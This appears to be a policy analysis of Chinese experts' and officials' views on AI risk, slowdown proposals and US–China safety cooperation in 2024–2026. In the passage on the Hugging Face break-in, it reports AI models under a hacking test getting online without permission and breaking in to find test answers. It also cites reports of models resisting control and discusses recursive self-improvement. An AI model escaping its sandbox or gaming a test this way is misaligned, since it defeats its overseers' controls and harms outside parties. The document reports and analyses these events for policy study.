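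Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is probably China's most respected computer scientist, and is the only one in the country with a Turing Award, the field's highest honour. Xi sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

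Xue Lan, a policy scholar also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In October 2023 he and Yao co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists, which *Science* later published. According to Sheehan, they asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. This would be a large sacrifice for Chinese companies that are trying to catch up.

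### What the unofficial dialogues have produced

Yao also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists meet and sign joint statements. In October 2023 they declared in Oxford that "coordinated global action" was critical to stop uncontrolled AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity. In March 2024 they met in Beijing and recommended red lines for developers. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, was among those who signed that statement. The dialogues had produced three statements by June 2025, and Xue had signed two of them.

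Joint statements are better evidence of agreement than separate speeches, because scientists from both countries have to accept the same wording. But the signatories can only recommend red lines, except that Zhang could apply them at Zhipu. Yao and Xue would have to persuade the government to adopt them.

The dialogue between Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution, which began in October 2019, deals with international security, including military uses of AI. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the two sides had held 14 rounds by June 2026, and each had published three reports on terminology.

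The two sides still have to agree on what would trigger the incident channel. The definitions from nearly seven years of meetings could help, because the experts have spent years comparing what each side means by its terms. Xiao writes that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about AI's future. But people who join such dialogues are probably more worried about AI than their colleagues, so their agreement may not extend far beyond the participants.

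### Advisers who put development first

At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, several senior Chinese advisers discussed the American calls for a slowdown. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that he opposed restrictions that hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reports that he wanted regulators to focus on making AI trustworthy.

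Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with constant innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Free Press Journal reported his remarks in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

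The comparison with aviation supports stricter rules than Gong proposed. Regulators approve each new type of airliner before it carries passengers and can ground the whole fleet after a crash. Similar rules for AI would delay some models. Market forces are also an odd safeguard, since competition for customers is one reason companies hurry.

Gao and Gong still favoured working with the United States. Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report, so that the new channel could start working. Gao said that conflict would hurt both countries and that cooperation would speed up AI progress, which he sees as a major benefit. Zeng also wants cooperation, but he wants it to make AI safe even if that takes longer.

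Xinhua's report on the forum's opening day quoted university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary on responsible AI and the city's role as a bridge to the world. It did not mention the dispute over a slowdown.

Di Dongsheng of Renmin University is more interested in competition. In *China's AI Strategy* (Di), a translation of his September 2025 essay, he compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a Daoist's search for immortality, and suspects that the breakthrough may never come. He prefers China's emphasis on practical uses in mines, ports, factories and hospitals. He wants Beijing to use subsidies and diplomacy to spread cheap Chinese AI to other countries, "even at a loss if necessary".

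Di likens this to Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built up strength in rural areas before trying to take the cities. If he is right about superintelligence, China has little need to work with the United States on controlling it, and the two countries are mainly rivals for customers. He mainly fears that AI will cause mass unemployment and divide society into people who control AI and people whom it controls, problems that each government could address at home.

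He has frequent exchanges with officials at the NDRC, the foreign ministry and the industry ministry, so his ideas may reach policymakers. But he wrote before the more capable models and the AI break-ins of 2026. His doubts about superintelligence are the weakest part of his case, because they rest on an analogy and a guess about how progress will level off, with little technical argument.

Chinese company leaders have talked more about chips than about runaway AI. Several spoke at a January 2026 summit in Beijing hosted by Tsinghua and Zhipu. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. The speakers said American computing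 capacity was 10 to 100 times larger than China's.

Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before becoming Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought China could catch up in three to five years. He saw the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle, but he worried more about researchers' attitudes. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said that Chinese researchers quickly master a method once someone has shown that it works, but too few take risks on untested ideas. American chips would not solve that problem, although contact with American research might help.

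One analyst suggested that these leaders sounded gloomy because they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). If so, Chinese companies wanted more American technology than their government was ready to allow.

### Has Gao Wen changed his mind?

Gao's remarks in Hong Kong seem to contradict his 2021 warning that self-improving AI could end in catastrophe. He gave that warning in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which he wrote with six others. The paper was partly policy advice, since an advisory project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering funded it.

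The abstract lists three sources of danger: people can't interpret how models work, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and an AGI might develop a consciousness that nobody can control. The authors recommend research on interpretable models, strict limits on an AGI's basic values, common technical standards and stronger international cooperation. Their recommendations in the abstract do not include a pause.

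The paper's reasoning is uneven. logogram points out that the authors use "consciousness" in one place to mean an ability to learn as people do, and elsewhere to mean a trait that helps AI evade control. They also propose giving AI human values through evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by trial and selection, but say in the next paragraph that reproducing human values this way would be extremely difficult. Still, they take the danger seriously and think technical work could reduce it.

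Gao's current position is consistent with the 2021 paper, because he can believe that AGI would be a catastrophe for an unprepared world and still think it a mistake to restrict today's ordinary systems. In Hong Kong he made an exception for systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and said restrictions should apply to those. Such systems are much like the ones the paper warned about. At the Shanghai conference in 2024, he also described AGI as a distant possibility.

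But Gao's policy works only if people can recognize a dangerous system in time. Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. Suppose a laboratory trains a model for three months, then finds in tests that it pursues goals nobody gave it. Gao's restrictions would apply only from that point, which would be too late if the model had already copied itself elsewhere. A required safety check before training would have applied three months earlier.

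Gao's exception may cover more than he intends. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that the panellists agreed the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, and that Xue said it had begun. If they are right, restrictions on systems that could outgrow their design might apply to some of the most advanced research at leading companies, which is what Amodei wants to slow down. Gao's emphasis seems to have changed more than his principles since 2021, when he was warning colleagues about a neglected danger. In 2026 he was answering Americans whose plan would have kept China behind.

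Huang Tiejun, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, has moved in a similar direction. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Other experts in mainland China and Hong Kong also supported it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. In 2025 Huang said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear, but the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has not produced much safety research.

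Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Taken literally, this would require developers to wait whenever safety fell behind, but Zhou presents it mainly as a reason to do more safety research.

### How experts' warnings reach official texts

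Scientists' warnings have reached the leadership largely through advisory bodies. In September 2021, a science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms that called for AI to remain always under human control. Two years later, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included almost the same demand. Within weeks, China sent a vice minister, a former AI researcher, to a summit at Bletchley Park in England, where it signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

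Sheehan describes this sequence but doesn't treat it as proof that Chinese leaders shared the scientists' fears. China had other reasons to sign, including not wanting to be left out when other countries wrote the rules.

The experts' clearest institutional success was the China AI Safety and Development Association. After Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, several Chinese scientists wanted China to have one. According to Singer and colleagues, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to compete to become China's institute. The association included many of them, so the government did not have to choose one. Its founders introduced it in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit.

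A document they shared there proposed much of what the scientists wanted, including that scientists and governments agree on red lines and that safety institutes work together alongside the UN. The English text also calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might threaten human existence. The Chinese text calls for early warnings about such systems (进行预警) but doesn't mention thresholds, which would be harder to agree on because someone has to decide how much danger is too much.

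The document also says that the world should be able to curb the distribution of dangerous models, which would be difficult with open-weight models. But in an article about the launch, Fu Ying defended open-source AI, arguing that transparency helps people find problems even if it makes misuse easier. So the association's supporters had not settled how to handle open models, one of the subjects on which American officials would most want Chinese help.

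After this point, expert advice stops turning into policy. In mid-2025 the association had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, while its British counterpart had more than 100 employees and about £50 million a year. The association's website seemed to be only in English. It mainly represented China abroad and advised the government, and showed few signs of testing Chinese models. Several of its members do test models, but tests for catastrophic misuse are still voluntary.

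Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. If so, officials could get most of what they wanted by sending experts to meetings, and had little reason to impose burdensome tests at home. But the experts gained status and access, which could matter a great deal if an accident led the leadership to seek advice.

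Their advice also becomes less specific by the time it reaches official policy. Yao and Xue wanted companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but Xi's Initiative asked only that AI remain under human control. CICIR singled out the United States, while most official texts address "all countries". General wording is easier for ministries to agree on, but companies can't tell from it what they are expected to do.

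An American safety institute that wanted to test models with the association would also face obstacles at home. The US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the association's members, on its Entity List, and there are proposed laws against joint AI research with China.

### No good survey of Chinese AI researchers

All of these people chose to speak in public, and most are senior. A survey could show whether ordinary researchers agree with them, but no good survey of Chinese AI researchers' views on cooperation with the United States seems to exist.

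The closest substitute is a survey of students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, described in the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* The survey received 1,028 valid responses, split almost evenly between the two universities. Eighty percent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that AI would be more beneficial than harmful for society, about 7 percent thought the harms could outweigh the benefits, and 12 percent were neutral or unsure. The students were also less keen on pausing AI development than American adults, 51 to 61 percent of whom supported a pause in two polls from 2023.

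Some of these students may now work in Chinese laboratories, but many were probably studying other subjects. The question about benefits and harms is also a poor measure of their views on cooperation, because someone who expects AI to do far more good than harm could still think a small chance of disaster is a reason to work with the United States.

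## Has progress in AI changed Chinese views on cooperation?

Since the spring of 2026, Chinese officials and Party publications have warned more often and more strongly that people could lose control of AI. The government has also resumed AI talks with Washington, but Chinese scholars had called for talks before the year's most alarming advances. Chinese opposition to a slowdown has not changed.

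### Fear or confidence?

Progress in AI could make Chinese leaders more or less willing to cooperate with the United States. Stronger systems might frighten them, in which case they would talk more about shared risks and offer more cooperation after an event such as an AI agent escaping from a test. But Chinese companies are also improving, which might make leaders more confident. In that case, they would lose interest in American help after an impressive Chinese release, and suspect that American safety proposals are meant to stop a rival.

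Progress could also turn Chinese confidence into fear. Eric Xu of Huawei wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies debate. If it isn't, Chinese laboratories will face those risks as they catch up. A strong Chinese model can damage trust too, because it may lead Washington to impose new restrictions, which Beijing then resents.

China's refusal to slow down doesn't show whether fear or confidence is stronger, because a country has reason to reject a freeze both when it is behind and when it expects to overtake its rival soon. What officials write about risk and whether they offer to talk are better evidence.

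### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from two months to two years. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, published late in the year, compares scores on dozens of tests and finds that the best Chinese models do about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at two to three months in the spring, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months.

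Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In June, Tang Jie of Zhipu told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

| Who | Date | American lead | Basis |
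|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Society | Spring 2026 | 2–3 months | Leading models, with figures on which models people use most |
| Tang Jie | June 2026 | Up to 9 months | When a Chinese model would match Mythos, announced in April |
| Donald Trump | September 2026 | 1–2 years | No method given |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | 6.5 months | Scores on dozens of tests |
| Sebastian Raschka | 3 December 2026 | About 3 months | Benchmark scores of models open to the public |

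The estimates differ partly because they compare different models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April without releasing it to the public, so a comparison of public models understates the American lead. Usage figures also reflect price, and a cheap model can be popular without being the most capable. Estimates also depend on when they were made, because the gap shrinks when a Chinese company releases a strong model and grows again when an American company releases a stronger one.

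A gap in test scores is also weak evidence of whether China can keep up. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Perceptions of the gap don't closely follow test scores. Qian describes Americans who accept that Chinese models are months behind but still expect China to win because of its engineers, data or electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips needed to turn that power into useful computing. As for engineers, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025.

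Chinese writers can also overrate their country's position. In May 2026 Yu Xiaohui, head of the state think tank CAICT, wrote in Qiushi that "iteration cycles" had shrunk from months to weeks, and that leading Chinese teams often match or overtake foreign rivals on key technologies within one or two cycles. That would put China only weeks behind, which none of the estimates supports, although Yu was writing about particular technologies, not whole models.

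### What Chinese sources said before and after each advance

| Advance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | The Central Committee calls for monitoring AI *anquan* (July 2024) | The Politburo stresses domestic chips and software, then global rules (April 2025) |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Xi warns of technology going out of control (January); scholars ask for talks (January and February) | The two governments agree to a dialogue (May); a planning official speaks of joint prevention (June) |
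| Kimi K3 and the Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | A Party magazine calls AI a tool and dismisses panic about it (June) | A writer on Qiushi's website calls loss of control a real risk (July); China accepts the incident channel (September) |
| Major mathematical proofs, September to November 2026 | Qiushi's website has already called loss of control a real risk (July) | Qiushi publishes a warning about human survival (November); Gao Wen calls development "paramount" (December) |

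DeepSeek's R1 model gave Chinese leaders reason to be more confident. The company said it had trained the model for $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Three months later, the Politburo held a study session on AI that focused on self-reliance, as would be expected if leaders had become more confident. But Xi also told officials to face China's weaknesses, and Chinese diplomats continued to ask for global safety rules that summer. The two governments held no AI talks in 2025, but this is weak evidence of Chinese confidence because Trump's officials had shown little interest in talks.

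Mythos alarmed some parts of the Chinese elite more than others. About ten days after Anthropic announced it, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met foreign scientists in London for the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety. They signed a statement warning that, within a year, people with limited technical skill could master some cyberattack methods that only states now have. They asked countries to work together on prevention, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The organizers must have planned the meeting before the announcement, so Mythos can explain at most part of the statement.

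In June, Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the NDRC, said that China would "explore" cooperation on AI oversight and "jointly" guard against safety risks. ChinaTalk notes that he was paraphrasing Xi. The NDRC coordinates AI policy, so his remark carries more weight than a scholar's, but it came a month after the Beijing summit, when most officials were speaking warmly about cooperation.

Writers on industry were much calmer. Yu's May essay said that AI was moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution" (自主进化), and presented this mainly as a chance for Chinese companies to catch up. The dangers he listed were lost jobs, and leaks and hijacked permissions in the agent that Chinese users call a "lobster" or "crayfish". In a June article in the Party magazine *Hongqi Wengao*, reproduced by *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei argued that AI was neither "digital life" nor another kind of mind. He feared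 that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgment. He also admitted that China still depended on foreign suppliers for high-end training chips.

In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the HK01 commentary *200多年來首次：中國正在搶佔世界科技革命的制高點* argued that DeepSeek's success might have been a one-off, but that a second such model proved how quickly China was advancing. It said China was in the front rank of a technological revolution for the first time since the 1760s. It also warned that China still trailed in basic research and needed protection against AI's risks.

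The Hugging Face break-in had a visible effect on the Party press. On 19 July, two days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, a commentator on Qiushi's website listed biased algorithms, narrow information feeds and misused data as AI's emerging risks. Five days later the website published a long article on the break-in. The article began by saying that something people had long worried about had finally happened.

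Zhong Yan explained in an article in Qiushi that OpenAI's researchers had loosened the models' safety limits to measure how well they could hack, but had not given them direct internet access. The models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face to look for material for the test that might be stored there. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. After quoting Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, and a sceptic, Yann LeCun, Zhong concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk.

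Zhong drew two conclusions that limit what this alarm could lead to. The first was that the answer was to govern AI faster, and "by no means" to refuse to develop it. The second was that the break-in showed what happens when a country leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety, as Zhong thought the United States did. A Chinese official could therefore take the danger seriously and still see it as an American failure.

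Xi's officials had almost certainly drafted his Shanghai speech before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the speech's warning about control was probably not a response to the incident. The speech is better evidence that concern was already rising.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes two events in July that had opposite effects on cooperation. A Chinese open-source model from Zhipu helped contain the Hugging Face break-in, which Xiao saw as proof that countries need each other when AI fails. But Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley, Americans accused Chinese companies of distillation, and Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The Chinese commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism". A Chinese vulnerability database also reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba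 banned its staff from using Claude. In this account, Chinese progress harmed cooperation mostly through the American reaction and little through Chinese overconfidence.

The autumn's mathematical results seem to have had the least effect. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers, found with the company's AI. There is no known official Chinese statement about what either result means for cooperation. Twelve days after the Riemann proof, Gao Wen was still arguing in Hong Kong that development came first. A proof shows how capable AI has become, but it has no victim, as a break-in does, so security officials have less reason to respond.

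### Three versions of an official safety framework

Changes in official wording are easiest to follow in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published in three versions.

| Version | Release date | On losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | AI may in future end up "attempting to seize control from humans" |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Preventing loss of control (防范失控) becomes one of the governing principles |
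| The 2026 version | 14 September 2026 | AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and the chance that it will develop too fast to control demands "attention and vigilance" |

The 2024 version already mentioned AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, but put it at the end of a list of ethical risks and described it as a future possibility. By 2026 the committee was citing reports that real models had resisted control. The main change is that the committee now sees warning signs of a risk it had treated as distant, and the new evidence probably accounts for much of that change.

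The release date is weak evidence of what prompted the latest version. TC260 has published each version in September, and its specialists can't have written the 2026 text in the two days after Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI. But they had time to take account of the July break-in.

The framework is guidance, so a company risks less by ignoring its passages on loss of control than by ignoring the binding rules on political content. It reflects the views of specialists under the internet regulator, and other parts of the government may rank the risks differently. Chen Yixin's essay on AI risks, published the day before, did not include loss of control in its main list.

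### An "intelligence explosion" in Qiushi

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published an article signed Qing Yuan (青原) on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. Most of it covers familiar subjects such as deepfakes, unequal access to computing power and slow international negotiations, but one passage goes further than anything the journal's website had published in July.

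Qing Yuan writes in Qiushi that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (脱离人类约束), and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even create major risks that "threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存). Qing Yuan adds that such risks spread quickly across borders and that no single country's controls and emergency response are enough.

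Readers disagree about how to translate 智能爆发. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) uses "intelligence explosion" but reports that some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely as an "intelligence burst". 爆发 can describe a volcanic eruption or the outbreak of an epidemic, while a bomb's explosion is usually 爆炸. A "burst" might mean only that AI is improving very quickly, whereas an "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI improves itself faster and faster.

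The context favours the stronger translation, because Qing Yuan says earlier in the article that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution" and that people can't use traditional methods to predict the limits of these agents' abilities. The dispute also matters less than it seems. Even if the word is translated as "burst", the Party journal still printed a warning about a threat to human survival.

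According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls a passage in a signed *Qiushi* article the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Both readings can be right, because the editors wouldn't print such a claim if they thought the leadership found it unacceptable, but a signed article doesn't require any ministry to act on it.

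The article gives some support to the cautious reading. The warning takes up one sentence at the end of a paragraph that first covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan recommends proceeding step by step and using AI to help govern AI, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan also quotes Xi at length, but none of the quotations mentions human survival.

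A later article also suggests that the phrase has not become standard. On 1 December, *People's Daily* published an article on "safe and controllable" AI by Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang mentions systems going out of control, and wants countries to cooperate on safety testing and emergency response and to share information about risks. But in the text that *Qiushi* reproduced, he doesn't mention an intelligence explosion or human survival, and he says that cooperation must protect China's security and development interests. Two weeks is a short time for a new phrase to spread, so one article isn't conclusive.

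Qing Yuan's sentence about single countries may matter more for cooperation than the one about survival. It states the shared-risk claim about as strongly as a Chinese text can. Yet Qing Yuan calls the UN framework the most authoritative, and names the United States only when contrasting Western ideas of individual rights with developing countries' values. Qing Yuan blames unnamed "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, and says the resulting loss of trust between major powers has held back work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The United States is plainly the main target, but the complaint also implies that China would like this work to go ahead.

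In an essay in the same journal six months earlier, Yu Xiaohui saw AI's "self-evolution" as an opening for Chinese companies, while Qing Yuan sees it as a reason governments can't keep up. AI progress between May and November may explain part of the difference. But Yu leads an institute under the industry ministry and was writing about competition, while Qing Yuan was writing about global governance, so the two might have disagreed in May as well.

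### Is a Chinese alarm still to come?

On 23 November The New York Times ran an opinion article called "China's A.I. Freak out Is Coming. Just Wait." According to the reply in Global Times, the article argued that American researchers who fear that a slowdown would give China the lead should be patient, because China will panic too and clamp down on its own companies.

Global Times answered that there was no such panic "now or on the horizon". Instead, it expected China to pursue its own chips and models more firmly as the American debate became more unsettled, especially if "hawkish voices" used the controversy to tighten export controls.

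Neither the newspaper nor the forecast offers much evidence about the future. The newspaper would deny that a panic was coming even if officials were drafting emergency rules, since admitting it would suggest that the Party had lost control. The forecast depends on Chinese leaders reacting to a dangerous model much as Americans reacted to Mythos. In July, four ChinaTalk contributors disagreed about what would happen once a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos.

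| Contributor | Release with little intervention | Ministries and trusted companies get access first | The state keeps the model secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | not compared here | not compared here | 45% |

Irene thought secrecy was the most likely outcome, partly because China has a long history of secret strategic projects, such as its early nuclear weapons programme. Aqib gave more weight to an open release because Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and then Kimi K3 had come out with no sign of close official scrutiny. All of them were guessing about a model that didn't exist yet. Chinese officials may restrict a powerful model because it frightens them, or because they want its hacking abilities for themselves.

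Even sincere alarm might not lead to cooperation. A government that restricted access to its best models would reduce the risk of misuse, but it would also have more to hide from American evaluators. The forecast therefore better supports the claim that China may slow some releases by itself than the claim that it will agree to slow down with the United States.

A *Global Times* contributor responded more warmly to a forecast by the American columnist Thomas Friedman, who predicted that around 2027 a "perfect AI storm" might force both countries to negotiate over regulation. The contributor agreed that the two countries urgently needed to cooperate, but objected to Friedman's advice that the United States should first rebuild its leverage, and wanted Washington to recognize China's abilities and treat it as an equal. On this view, a narrower gap is a reason to cooperate on better terms, which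 the simple confidence explanation doesn't predict.

### Summits, the trade truce and chip controls

Diplomacy and trade may explain some of what looks like a reaction to AI. Official praise for the United States as a partner appeared mostly after the Beijing summit in May. Officials would probably have spoken more warmly then even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

The timing also suggests that progress in AI affected America's willingness to talk more than China's. China had joined government talks in 2024, and Zhao Hai and Fu Ying called for more talks in January and February 2026. The Trump administration took up the subject only after Mythos. Bessent then announced the talks and later proposed the incident channel. China accepted both, but it might well have done so a year earlier if Washington had asked.

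The trade truce gives Beijing another reason to discuss AI. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent handle AI under the same arrangement as tariffs, so refusing to discuss it could have damaged trade negotiations that matter a great deal to China. The truce expires in January. If it collapses and Chinese officials still want to discuss AI incidents, it will be easier to tell their interest in the subject from their interest in trade.

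Beijing has a reason to talk about AI safety if US chip controls hurt China and it hopes to loosen them, but it has less to gain if the controls no longer matter. In November, Global Times' *Hyping supremacy of US chips is too narcissistic* claimed that new controls were rapidly becoming less effective, and cited the Chinese company iFlytek's choice to train its models on domestic chips. But later that month the same newspaper expressed concern that Washington might tighten chip exports again, which suggests that the controls still mattered.

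Xiao suggested in September that neither government should announce new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November, eleven days before the planned AI session. If that session did not take place, the chip rules would explain it at least as well as any change in Chinese leaders' views on AI.

### Why more fear has not produced a slowdown

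Yi Zeng made the best-known Chinese case of 2026 for a slower pace in February, before any of the year's major shocks. He told People's Daily (2026) that haste could lead humanity into irreversible disaster and warned against an AI "arms race". After Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in, more official texts described the danger in similar terms, but they didn't recommend slowing down.

Chinese companies have become more open about wanting AI that improves itself. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks people in these companies increasingly take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. That would help explain why they discuss self-improvement as a research plan while TC260 lists it as a hazard.

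Unlike their American counterparts, many Chinese scientists also don't expect a rapid loop of software building better software, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. People who expect gradual progress have less reason to stop in advance, because they should have time to notice and correct problems. China's latest Five-Year Plan also treats AGI as a separate goal from general-purpose models, so slowing work on AGI would now go against a national plan.

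Fear of AI can even make people work faster to build it. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently, published a blog post on 13 September that spread widely in China. He expected AI to match his own work within six months to a year. He wrote that he kept working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

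A joint slowdown is meant to solve this problem by letting people like Liu stop without leaving the field to their competitors. But Liu trusts American companies even less than he trusts the technology. He compared Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, and readers on Chinese technology forums mostly supported him. He wants the strongest AI to be cheap and open to everyone. That would make a slowdown harder to enforce, because anyone could keep developing the models he had helped release.
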